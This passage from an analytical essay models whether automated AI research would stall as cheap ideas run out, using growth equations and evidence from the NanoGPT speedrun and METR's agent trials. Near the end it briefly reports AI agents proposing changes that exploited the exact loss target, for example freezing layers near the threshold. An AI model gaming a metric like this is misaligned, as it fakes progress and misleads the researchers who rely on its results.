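| Holds up until the last doubling or two (logistic) | 5 | 16 |
| In proportion to the fraction left | 4.56 | 5.7 |
| As the square of the fraction left | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The logistic row uses Ord's S-shaped curve for the end of an intelligence explosion, in which the slowdown depends on the level of software instead of the number of doublings found. The size of the boom varies thirtyfold with the shape of the decline, for the same six doublings.

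One agent's research log gives some idea of how the supply of easily tested ideas runs out. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent improve an unusual image-recognition network for ten weeks, making one change at a time and keeping it only if accuracy improved. On the first dataset, a standard set of small images, the log divides into three stretches.

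| Experiments | Successful | Average gain per success (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 |
| 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 |

The share of experiments that succeeded fell only threefold, but the gain per experiment fell about a hundredfold. Measuring in points of accuracy exaggerates this fall, because there is less room to improve near 100%. If we count halvings of the error rate instead, the fall is about 37-fold. During the last stretch, an average of about 5% of the total gain from these 42 experiments was still to come, so a proportional rule would predict a fall of twentyfold at most. The decline was therefore steeper than in the model, which would mean a weaker boom. The gains were also much more uneven than any smooth curve, since the first accepted change supplied four fifths of the total gain in accuracy.

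This was one run of one agent, though, and the agent caused part of the decline. It kept making small variations on its current best design, even after writing in its log that it should try something fundamentally different. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports the same habit in other agents, which began with varied ideas and then turned to adjusting settings and combining existing models.

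S depends partly on who is searching, so a stock that looks empty to one searcher may still hold many ideas that another can find. In one test, Gao and colleagues started a single agent from a design that their teams had already improved, and it found nothing more in 100 experiments. Starting from the same design, the teams found seven further improvements.

### New ideas from old ones

The model also treats the stock as fixed, but one discovery often makes others possible. If each doubling that researchers find opens up q new cheaply testable doublings, the stock shrinks by only 1 − q for each doubling found, and the model behaves as if it had started with a stock of S/(1 − q).

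| New cheap doublings per doubling found (q) | Effective stock when S = 6 | Peak speed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 181 |
| 1 | Unlimited | No peak |

A peak of 181 is not believable, because limits on chips, coordination and retraining would slow progress long before it got that high. But the table shows that moderate replenishment affects the results more than almost anything else in the model, and that the depletion argument fails completely at q = 1.

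Olsson's *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (2005) treats the opportunity for further invention as a resource that people can exhaust in the short run and renew in the long run. Growiec and Schumacher's *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence* (2012) turns this idea into a growth model with two kinds of research. Incremental innovations raise productivity but use up opportunity, while radical innovations create new opportunity without directly raising productivity. If existing knowledge helps radical research less than opportunity helps incremental research, depletion outpaces renewal and growth eventually halts, even though radical innovations keep arriving. Otherwise growth can continue, sometimes in cycles, as researchers move between the two kinds of work.

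This is a worry for automated research, because a company that rewards measurable gains would direct most of its agents to incremental work. Safdar and Saadeldin's rule of keeping only changes that improved accuracy limited their search to such work. It would have discarded an idea that made the network slightly worse but opened up a better line of research. Tang and Yang's finding that AI-generated ideas stay close to the papers they start from suggests that q would be low for current systems. Using more agents may partly compensate, since in Olsson's model more researchers bring more frequent changes of paradigm in the long run, though their effect on short-run growth is uncertain.

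New ideas may also have to come from outside. In Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues' *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025), established firms improve their technology step by step until they run out of ideas, and progress resumes when newcomers bring in a different technology. Something similar happened on a small scale with Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, whose run of failures ended when the experimenters gave it access to published research and encouraged it to change the code as well as the settings. Its success rate rose from 21% to 38%, but the average gain per success hardly changed, at 0.19 points, so the supply of ideas was still far from fully restored.

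There is some evidence of larger refills for AI research as a whole. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun as a live idea if at least ten papers used it in each of two successive years, and as dead after three years without such use. The number of live ideas followed an S-shaped curve after each breakthrough. AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and then the transformer each raised the level at which the curve flattened. Each time, the number of live ideas later dropped below that level, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The curve has already begun to bend downwards since the arrival of large language models, though there are too few years of data to be sure.

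In the model's terms, breakthroughs refill the stock of ideas, and researchers then use it up faster each time. Lu and colleagues attribute this to researchers concentrating their attention, since more than half of those who changed field moved into AI. But they counted words, and a field can use fewer distinct nouns while its algorithms keep improving. The study also doesn't show whether the new ideas were cheap to test.

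If refills of cheap ideas depend on outside breakthroughs, they may not speed up at all as the automated workforce grows. Suppose new cheap ideas arrive at a steady rate, measured in doublings per year, whatever the automated researchers do. Once the original stock is gone, a huge workforce finds each new idea almost as soon as it appears, so progress in the cheap stream settles at the arrival rate. If the stream's speed before automation was one doubling a year, an arrival rate of half a doubling a year would leave it at half its old speed, and adding more researchers would make no difference. An arrival rate of two doublings a year would leave it permanently twice as fast as before automation, though progress would still slow after the initial boom.

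## How the result depends on the expensive ideas that remain

Once the ideas that take little compute to test run out, progress depends on ideas that take a lot. In the example, these ideas supplied two of the company's three doublings a year before automation. If large tests still need as much compute as before, progress falls from its peak of 7.7 doublings a year to 2, a third below its starting speed. But by then the six doublings from small tests have made the company's software 64 times more efficient, and some of that efficiency may reduce the compute that large tests need.

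The cost pass-through, theta (θ), is the number of times the cost of a test halves when software efficiency doubles. At θ = 1, each doubling halves the cost. At θ = 0.5, it takes two doublings to halve the cost, and at θ = 0, better software does not lower the cost.

### How much pass-through prevents a stall

Compute limits the expensive stream, so if each test costs half as much, the company can run twice as many and the stream goes twice as fast. Six cheap doublings halve the cost 6θ times. When the cheap ideas are gone, the expensive stream therefore runs at

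speed = 2 × 2^(6θ) doublings a year

| θ | Peak total speed (doublings a year) | Speed once the cheap ideas are gone | Compared with 3 before automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 2 | Stall |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 3.0 | Back to the old speed |
| 0.25 | 10.2 | 5.7 | Nearly twice as fast |
| 0.5 | 17.2 | 16 | Five times as fast |

These figures count only the doublings from ideas that are cheap to test. Research on expensive ideas also produces some doublings during the boom, which would lower test costs further but leave fewer expensive ideas to find.

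In this example a stall requires θ to be below 0.1. Even a weak pass-through is enough to prevent one, because the expensive stream only has to speed up by half to replace what the cheap ideas used to supply. More generally, if cheap ideas supplied a fraction f of progress before automation, the expensive stream has to become 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so

θ needed to avoid a stall = log2(1/(1 − f)) / S

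| Cheap share of progress before automation | S = 1.4 | S = 3 | S = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One half | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Two thirds | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

A small stock of cheaply testable ideas makes a stall more likely, because it does less to lower the cost of large tests. It also produces little or no boom, so the largest booms are the least likely to end in a stall, unless θ is close to zero.

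The calculation assumes that the six cheap doublings improve the whole system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes temporary "growth spurts" that occur when AI speeds up work on only one of two components that a system needs. If the costs of the two components add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency. Suppose both components cost 1 unit at first, and six doublings make one of them 64 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.016, so the company gains slightly less than one doubling overall. To avoid a stall, θ would then have to be 0.6 instead of 0.1. The paper adds that some components have low ceilings. If a kernel already runs at 50% of a chip's potential, for example, researchers can at most double its speed. It also expects AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making models cheaper to run, and less with network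 design.

The example is too pessimistic in another way, because it assumes that labour can't speed up the expensive stream. Automated researchers may choose large experiments better than people do. If they were as accurate as the predictor described earlier, which judged 77% of ideas correctly, 27% of the ideas a company tested would work instead of 10%. If there were plenty of ideas to choose from, this would raise the expensive stream from 2 doublings a year to 5.4 with no pass-through. Nobody has tested such predictions on very large runs, but a success rate of 15% would be enough to avoid the stall.

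### Whether progress can speed up again

Each doubling from the expensive stock makes the remaining tests cheaper but leaves fewer ideas to find. The calculation is the same as for the cheap stock, with θ in place of λ. Progress accelerates again only while more than 1.44/θ doublings remain in the expensive stock. This threshold is 14 doublings at θ = 0.1, 5.8 at θ = 0.25 and 2.9 at θ = 0.5.

The table takes θ = 0.25, so progress starts at 5.7 doublings a year when the cheap ideas run out.

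| Expensive doublings left | Highest speed from then on (doublings a year) | Months until speed falls below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 20 | 19 | 21 |

Test costs and θ determine how fast progress is when the cheap ideas run out. The size of the remaining stock of expensive ideas determines how long progress continues at that speed and whether it can accelerate again. A stock of 20 doublings lasts less than twice as long as a stock of 6, because the company works through the larger stock faster. If θ is zero, a larger stock only prolongs the slow progress.

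### Ideas along a range of test costs

A more realistic model lets the size of test an idea needs vary continuously, instead of sorting ideas into two groups. It assumes that ideas the company can already test provide six doublings of software gain. The unlocking rate, rho (ρ), is the number of further doublings of software gain that become available when the largest test the company can run doubles in size.

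Each doubling of software efficiency makes the largest affordable test 2^θ times as large, which brings ρθ new doublings within reach. The first S doublings therefore bring Sρθ more, those bring S(ρθ)² more, and so on. If ρθ is below 1, the series adds up to

total reachable gain = S/(1 − ρθ)

With S = 6, the total is 8 doublings if the product ρθ is 0.25 and 24 if it is 0.75. If ρθ is 1 or more, the total has no limit in the model. The formula is the same as the one for discoveries that lead to other discoveries, with ρθ in place of q, but here the stock refills because tests come to need less compute. If hardware is fixed and ρθ is below 1, progress eventually stops.

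New hardware changes this. Suppose experiment compute doubles every year. The largest affordable test then grows by one doubling a year because of the new chips, and by θ more for each doubling of software efficiency. A large enough workforce finds ideas as soon as they come within reach, so the long-run speed g must satisfy g = ρ(1 + θg). Solving for g gives

long-run speed = ρ/(1 − ρθ) doublings a year

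If ρ is 1, this is 1.3 doublings a year at θ = 0.25 and 4 at θ = 0.75. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the total stock of chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, or 1.7 doublings. If experiment compute grew that fast, these speeds would rise to 2.3 and 6.9.

The formula doesn't include the size of the workforce. If human researchers were already finding ideas as fast as growing compute brought them within reach, automation would not change the long-run speed. If they were falling behind, automated researchers would clear the backlog in a boom, and progress would then settle at a higher speed than before. So a lasting stall would occur only if hardware growth slowed or if human researchers had been using up ideas faster than growing compute replaced them.

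Nobody has measured ρ, but past progress gives a rough idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises Gundlach and colleagues' findings as efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, a difference of 0.74 doublings a year. Frontier training compute grew by about two doublings a year, which suggests a ρ of 0.4. This figure is shaky because it covers only pretraining and mostly reflects the transformer, whose benefits grew with scale long after its discovery. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few such innovations.

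*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, as its highest estimate for all software progress. If growing compute brought all of that progress within reach and θ was zero, ρ would be 1.7. If θ was 1, part of the progress would be explained by tests needing less compute, and ρ would be 0.6. The product ρθ is below 1 in both cases, so these figures don't support the idea of unlimited progress on fixed hardware. But ρ is higher if human researchers did not keep up with the ideas within reach.

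| Outcome | Two streams, S = 6 | Continuous range of test costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting stall | θ below 0.1, and experiment compute stays fixed | ρθ below 1, and long-run speed below the old speed |
| Pause | θ below 0.1, but new chips arrive later | ρθ below 1, and the next chips arrive after the reachable ideas have run out |
| Slowdown only | θ between about 0.1 and 0.6 | ρθ below 1, but long-run speed at least as high as the old speed |
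| No slowdown | θ above about 0.6 | ρθ of 1 or more |

The last two rows of the two-stream column assume a large stock of expensive ideas. Above a θ of about 0.6, the expensive stream gains speed faster than the cheap stream loses it, so total speed never falls while that stock lasts. A pause could be short. For example, if θ were zero but experiment compute began doubling every year once the cheap ideas had run out, the expensive stream would return progress to its old speed in seven months.

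### Can labour replace experiments?

Forecasters have mostly approached the compute problem by asking how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ). In their standard formula, research effort is

effort = (½ × C^x + ½ × L^x)^(1/x), where x = 1 − 1/σ

C is experiment compute and L is labour, each as a multiple of today's amount. The coefficients of one half give them equal weight. If σ is above 1, enough labour can replace compute. If σ is below 1, x is negative, so L^x shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and with compute fixed, effort cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its present level.

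| σ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI used a value of 0.7, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon stall. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide. These estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every employee at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a sixfold speedup.

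Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If σ is in that range, a shortage of compute would hardly matter until cognitive labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson bases this judgement mainly on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping them early, so someone who doubts those gains could reasonably accept a lower ceiling.

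The argument most relevant to depletion is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because experiments use it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, which corresponds to θ = 1. Both inputs to research would then grow even if hardware stayed fixed, which would remove the shortage the objection depends on.

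Davidson considers the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, such as those that use 1% of a company's compute, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of these a company can run. Davidson repeats that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs also grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. Davidson argues that this would have slowed algorithmic progress if the objection were right, but it did not.

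A critic could respond that the number may have fallen for the world but not for each leading company, since a company that spends a hundred times as much on its final training run can also spend a hundred times as much on tests. We would need companies' internal records to settle this. Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks, defined as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware. That rise is nearly 17 doublings, far more than the cheaply testable ideas in the example could supply, so most of the doublings would have to come from ideas that are now expensive to test.

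Some models do not cover this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, counts only the compute that runs automated researchers. It notes that experiment compute could limit progress but leaves that limit to future work.

### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. The method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute, so if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company should raise its research compute per employee by σ percent.

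The first version treats compute itself as an input to research. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. This gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute.

In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute

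Here x allows for extrapolation from small runs, and equals 1,000 if a test at a thousandth of the frontier's size is informative. Frontier runs grew so fast that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, which implies that these experiments had no good substitute. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which Whitfill and Wu read as zero because σ can't be negative. If σ is zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

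The second version assumes θ = 0. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make research compute and training compute more effective by the same factor, so the gain cancels out of the ratio. Choosing between the two versions therefore partly means choosing an assumption about pass-through.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu used one press report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024 to set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Under this assumption, the second version also uses training compute to explain a quantity they calculated from training compute, which probably accounts for much of its very close fit (R² = 0.98).

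Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. The two figures may be based on different classifications of the same runs, since a company can train a large model and never release it. Using this estimate would imply 27 times as many near-frontier experiments, but it would not affect the estimates of σ if the ratio stayed the same over time.

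Whitfill and Wu found similar results when they used only DeepMind's data or left out 2024. The exception was when they calculated the price of compute differently, which lowered their first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. We also get 0.89 if we assume that better algorithms halve the cost of experiments every eight months. Under that assumption, the price of compute has fallen by more than chip prices alone, so companies' purchases look like a weaker response to the fall. With a σ of 0.89, unlimited labour could speed up research by at most about 300-fold.

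A low σ does not rule out acceleration, however. Suppose labour is so abundant that only the number of experiments limits research effort. With hardware fixed, that number grows as A^θ. Putting it into the law of motion gives a net feedback of λθ − β, which is positive if

θ > 1/r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The necessary θ would then range from 0.83 at the lowest r to 0.53 at the highest. If these estimates of r are too high because compute was growing at the time, θ has to be higher. The paper reaches a compatible conclusion from Whitfill and Wu's work. It says that the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, but that nobody knows whether they do.

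### What counts as frontier scale

Participants in online discussions of Davidson's argument disagreed about what "frontier scale" means. Some meant the size of the largest current training runs. They pointed out that many ideas look promising in small runs and then fail in large ones, so companies test new methods close to the size at which they will use them, within a factor of a hundred by one guess. Others meant the scale needed to reach a particular goal, such as an AI system that can automate research. That scale does not grow when a company builds a larger data centre, and it shrinks as algorithms improve.

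The two meanings imply different values of θ. For example, a frontier run might use 5 × 10^26 operations and a test 1% of that, or 5 × 10^24. If software efficiency doubles, the company could match its existing model with half as many operations, but it will probably use all its compute to train a better one. If the test has to resemble the new model, it still takes 5 × 10^24 operations, and θ is zero. If the test only needs a model as capable as a smaller version of the old one, it takes half as many operations, and θ is 1.

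One objection to the first meaning is that developers still use the transformer and mixture of experts at scales far beyond those of the original experiments. Taken strictly, the first meaning implies that such old discoveries would be useless for new models. The reply was that old gains carry over, but further gains need ever more resources. Davidson, for example, doubted that any number of experiments on GPT-2-sized models could have led to reasoning models or tool use, because such small models aren't capable enough to give any signal.

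A company could also have its automated researchers aim for a smaller final training run. If that run used 5 × 10^24 operations instead of 5 × 10^26, a test at 1% of its size would need a hundredth as much compute. The company would give up 6.6 doublings of training compute, slightly more than the total gain in the example from ideas that can be tested with little compute. This would be worthwhile only if the extra tests produced gains of more than 6.6 doublings, or if the methods also worked in a larger run afterwards.

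Pass-through probably depends on why an idea needs a large test. Reinforcement learning on reasoning needs a model that already solves some problems. Better algorithms can produce such a model with less compute, so θ should be close to 1. The benefit of the Chinchilla rule depended on the number of operations in the run, and a more efficient algorithm does not necessarily make that benefit appear with fewer operations. For ideas like that, θ may be close to zero, except where faster kernels let the same hardware perform the operations in less time.

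The result also depends on the kind of software progress. Some improvements make trained models cheaper to run but not to train. They enlarge the automated workforce and lower the cost of experiments that mainly generate data, but do little for experiments that train networks. If most of the gains from cheaply testable ideas were of this kind, the boom could be large and the pass-through small, which is the combination most likely to lead to a stall.

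The historical evidence doesn't settle the value of θ either. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, more than the comparison with nanochat suggested. The pass-through was therefore about 1 for anyone who only needed to test ideas at GPT-2's level. But the compute used for each published innovation rose over a similar period, perhaps because researchers needed larger tests.

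### Ideas that open only at larger scale

ρ is constant in the model, but each doubling in the size of tests may not bring the same amount of progress within reach. In one of two pictures that Forethought contrasts, most improvements are scale-independent, and researchers draw them from a single fixed stock. More compute then lets researchers run more experiments, but a larger experiment is no better than a small one at revealing a good idea.

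If most improvements are scale-dependent, there are many stocks of ideas, and each becomes available when training runs are large enough for its ideas to make a noticeable difference. Researchers explore each stock further as more of them get enough compute, so the stocks that require larger runs have been explored less thoroughly. This suggests that much of the remaining progress may come from ideas that are expensive to test.

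Larger runs can also make an idea easier to recognise. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026. A badly built one might then be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but its inventors could still hardly miss the advantage. In small runs, a well-tuned older method can hide the benefit of a new one. More compute can thus partly replace good judgement about which ideas to pursue. This helps explain why fixed hardware might still hold back automated researchers with excellent judgement.

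Forethought argues that this picture could lower or raise a forecast of progress on fixed hardware. It lowers the forecast because past progress looks slower once we remove the effect of growing compute. It could raise the forecast because the next scale could make far more ideas testable than earlier scales did, which weakens the case for extrapolating from past progress. Forethought suggests that a software intelligence explosion at 10^32 operations might yield many algorithms that were out of reach at 10^27.

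In the model, the timing of automation then matters a great deal. Going from 10^27 to 10^32 operations takes 16.6 doublings, which would bring between six and seven doublings of software gain within reach with a ρ of 0.4, and 28 with a ρ of 1.7. If the hardware was ready before automation arrived and human researchers had not yet found these ideas, automated researchers would start with many more ideas they could test and could produce a much larger boom. If automation came before the hardware, these ideas would stay out of reach until the hardware was ready.

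The policy proposal *AI 2040* would, if it worked, create this kind of backlog by letting training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic research. Forethought doubts that researchers could avoid finding the new ideas for that long, because the ideas become more obvious as runs grow. On this view, a cap on the size of training runs would be more effective than people had assumed, since it would also keep later stocks of ideas out of reach.

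In Forethought's November 2026 podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why breakthroughs such as the transformer and mixture of experts produce gains only at large scale, and what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. The earlier evidence suggests that such researchers could still find something like the transformer but might miss something like the Chinchilla rule.

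The size of the budgets also depends on how a company allocates its chips. In the earlier example, 20 million automated researchers shared 5 × 10^26 operations equally every hundred days. A single test at 1% of frontier scale would take about as much compute as 150,000 of them receive in four and a half months. If managers pooled all the compute instead, the company could run a hundred such tests every hundred days, enough to compare fifty new ideas with the old method. If one idea in ten worked and each success improved efficiency by 10%, this would produce about 2.5 doublings of efficiency a year, slightly more than the expensive stream in the example.

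## What happens when one cheap problem is worked intensively

How far a boom goes depends on how quickly the hit rate falls as ideas run out. So far, the only direct evidence has been one agent's log of 42 experiments. Small public research problems offer more evidence because each trial is quick, the score is clear, and many people and AI agents have worked on the same problem for months or years.

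### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented of these problems is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. The starting point was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the network, the optimiser, the settings and the code that runs on the chips, but not the hardware or the target. Each new record builds on the code of the previous one, and the changes are public.

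| Period | Record at start and end | Doublings of speed | Doublings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 3 minutes to 86 seconds | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| March to June 2026 | 86 to 77 seconds | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| June to October 2026 | 77 to 39.9 seconds | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 28 October 2026 | 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 2.6 | A single record |

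The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes through the first half of 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds after July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. One reader of that post had believed the contest was saturated after the first 15-fold gain. By June 2026 progress had slowed to about a tenth of its original pace, and a forecaster could have fitted a depletion curve to the records.

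The record then nearly halved in less than five months, and the method in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it sixfold in one step by retrieving hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens, and supplying them to the network. The earlier improvements Brunborg lists from the start of 2025 onward together amount to 5.4-fold. Counting from January 2025, when the contest first appeared to be exhausted, it has produced a 27-fold gain, compared with 15-fold before.

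N-gram hints may help large models much less than they help a tiny model trained for a few seconds, because large models already predict common word sequences well. But for this one problem, an estimate of the remaining stock of ideas based on the recent pace of progress would have been off by several doublings.

Before that jump, gains per record had been small but steady. The first 29 improvements in Brunborg's list took the record from 214 seconds to 132, with a median improvement of 1.2% and a maximum of 7.6%. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, most of the contest's gains came from using fewer arithmetic operations, and only a small part from running the same operations faster. The records therefore mostly reflect the kind of algorithmic progress the depletion argument is about.

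### What a 1% improvement costs

Gains per record can stay steady while the work behind each record grows. In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, tried to estimate this work by interviewing two people who had set 25 of the first 82 records. For six of these records, they reported 142 hours of work and a total gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of the time went into ideas that failed.

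METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate from each record's code and discussion how many hours of work it took. The estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Until about January 2025, a 1% improvement cost around $200, because contestants were mostly copying or adapting techniques other researchers had already published. The cost then rose about twelvefold and stayed level while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

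The hours needed per doubling stayed level, but they were measured over only one doubling, too few to show that depletion had stopped. In the cheap-stock model, if six doublings are left, finding one lowers the hit rate by a sixth and raises the hours per doubling by 20%. METR could not have detected so small a change, because its model's estimates of hours agreed only weakly with the contributors' own. If only one and a half doublings had been left, the hours per doubling would have tripled, which would have been easier to notice. The level hours are therefore evidence that the stock was not nearly empty, and the later records confirm this.

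The same figures imply contradictory values of the feedback parameter r. METR points out that a constant price implies a β of about zero, which would make r enormous. But METR's estimate of cumulative spending rose from about $50,000 to $250,000 over this period, or 2.3 doublings, while speed rose by 1.2 doublings. Dividing 1.2 by 2.3 gives an r of about 0.5, well below the threshold for acceleration. This division is valid only if effort grew at a steady percentage rate, which nobody has shown. METR also doubts that the price would stay constant over a wider range, so I would not put much weight on either value of r.

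The true cost is probably higher than $2,500. METR did not count the work of the researchers whose papers the contestants used, or the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. For comparison, it estimates that all the contestants' work took 1,650 hours.

METR also left out compute, but this hardly matters. One contributor paid about $3,000 for the compute behind 18 records, and one of the two said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The depletion argument predicts this bottleneck for problems with cheap tests, at least while humans do the research.

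### How soon agents run out of ideas

METR then gave AI agents the same problem to find what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick gains at first before their progress levels off, while the cost of each 1% improvement by humans stays the same. Agents are therefore the better value only below the horizon.

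Each agent started from record 78, set in March 2026 at 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 on AI models and chips over five days, with continuous use of 32 H100s. METR chose a recent record because, in trials that started from a late-2024 record, at least one model had applied later records from memory. METR also did at least 40 reruns of every solution that an agent claimed as progress, because a lucky run can look like a 1% improvement.

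The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was noise. The other four models had horizons between about $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.3% from its first $3,300 of spending. The rest of its budget raised the total to only about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%.

These horizons depend on how much a 1% improvement costs people, which is uncertain. At $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The agents wasted money. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, whereas human contestants mostly worked on a single chip. METR expects better-organised agents to reach the same gains for less money, but doubts they would get much further.

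METR explains the flattening by comparing ideas to apples on a tree. An agent picks the apples within its reach faster and more cheaply than a person does, then stops. Running the same agent again adds little because it reaches for the same apples. The person can still climb higher and finds about as many apples as before.

The agents' ideas fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from the two best models good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Two of the rejected ideas exploited the exact loss target, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was within a thousandth of it.

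However, agents are quickly becoming more capable. In 2025, agents in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* struggled to reproduce known records even with hints describing the improvement. By April 2026, four records were credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent had discovered that the code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Wang (2026) reported that in June an automated system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of 3%, which is twice what METR measured for its best agent.

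The most useful comparison of models comes from another track of the same contest. In this track the network and data are fixed, contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for AI research, covers 153 runs by 18 models. The runs started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record at the time was 2,600. The table shows the best run from each of four models.

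| Model | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day afterwards | Length of run (days) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 280 | 37 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 66 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 110 | 81 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 130 | 23 | 6.1 | 36% |

All four models slowed down after the first day, Fable 5 by a factor of more than seven. But Fable 5 saved more steps on its first day than Opus 4.8 did in three days, so when one model runs out of ideas, that is weak evidence about what its successor will find. GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in METR's study, closed only 8% of the gap. METR's horizons are therefore probably too low for the models of late 2026.

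This test was easier than METR's in one respect, because the agents began well behind the human record and could make progress without finding anything people had missed. Fable 5 ended at 2,726 steps, still 126 steps behind the record.

### Do the gains carry over?

One improvement from the speedrun, the optimiser Muon, has clearly carried over to very large models. It first appeared as the contest's third record. METR could point to no other breakthrough of comparable influence among the records up to March 2026, though some of the later inventions are too recent to judge.

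Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a Python script of about 630 lines released in March 2026, tested transfer more directly. According to Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), the script has a language model edit some training code, run an experiment, and keep the change if the result improves. The article reports that engineers on Amazon's book recommendation team used the script in their production system.

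Karpathy ran the loop for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, or 3%. These changes also helped when Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model, and their gains added up. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. However, doubling the depth is only a small step towards frontier scale. Nanochat had also received much less tuning than the speedrun code, which may be why an agent could still find so many improvements.

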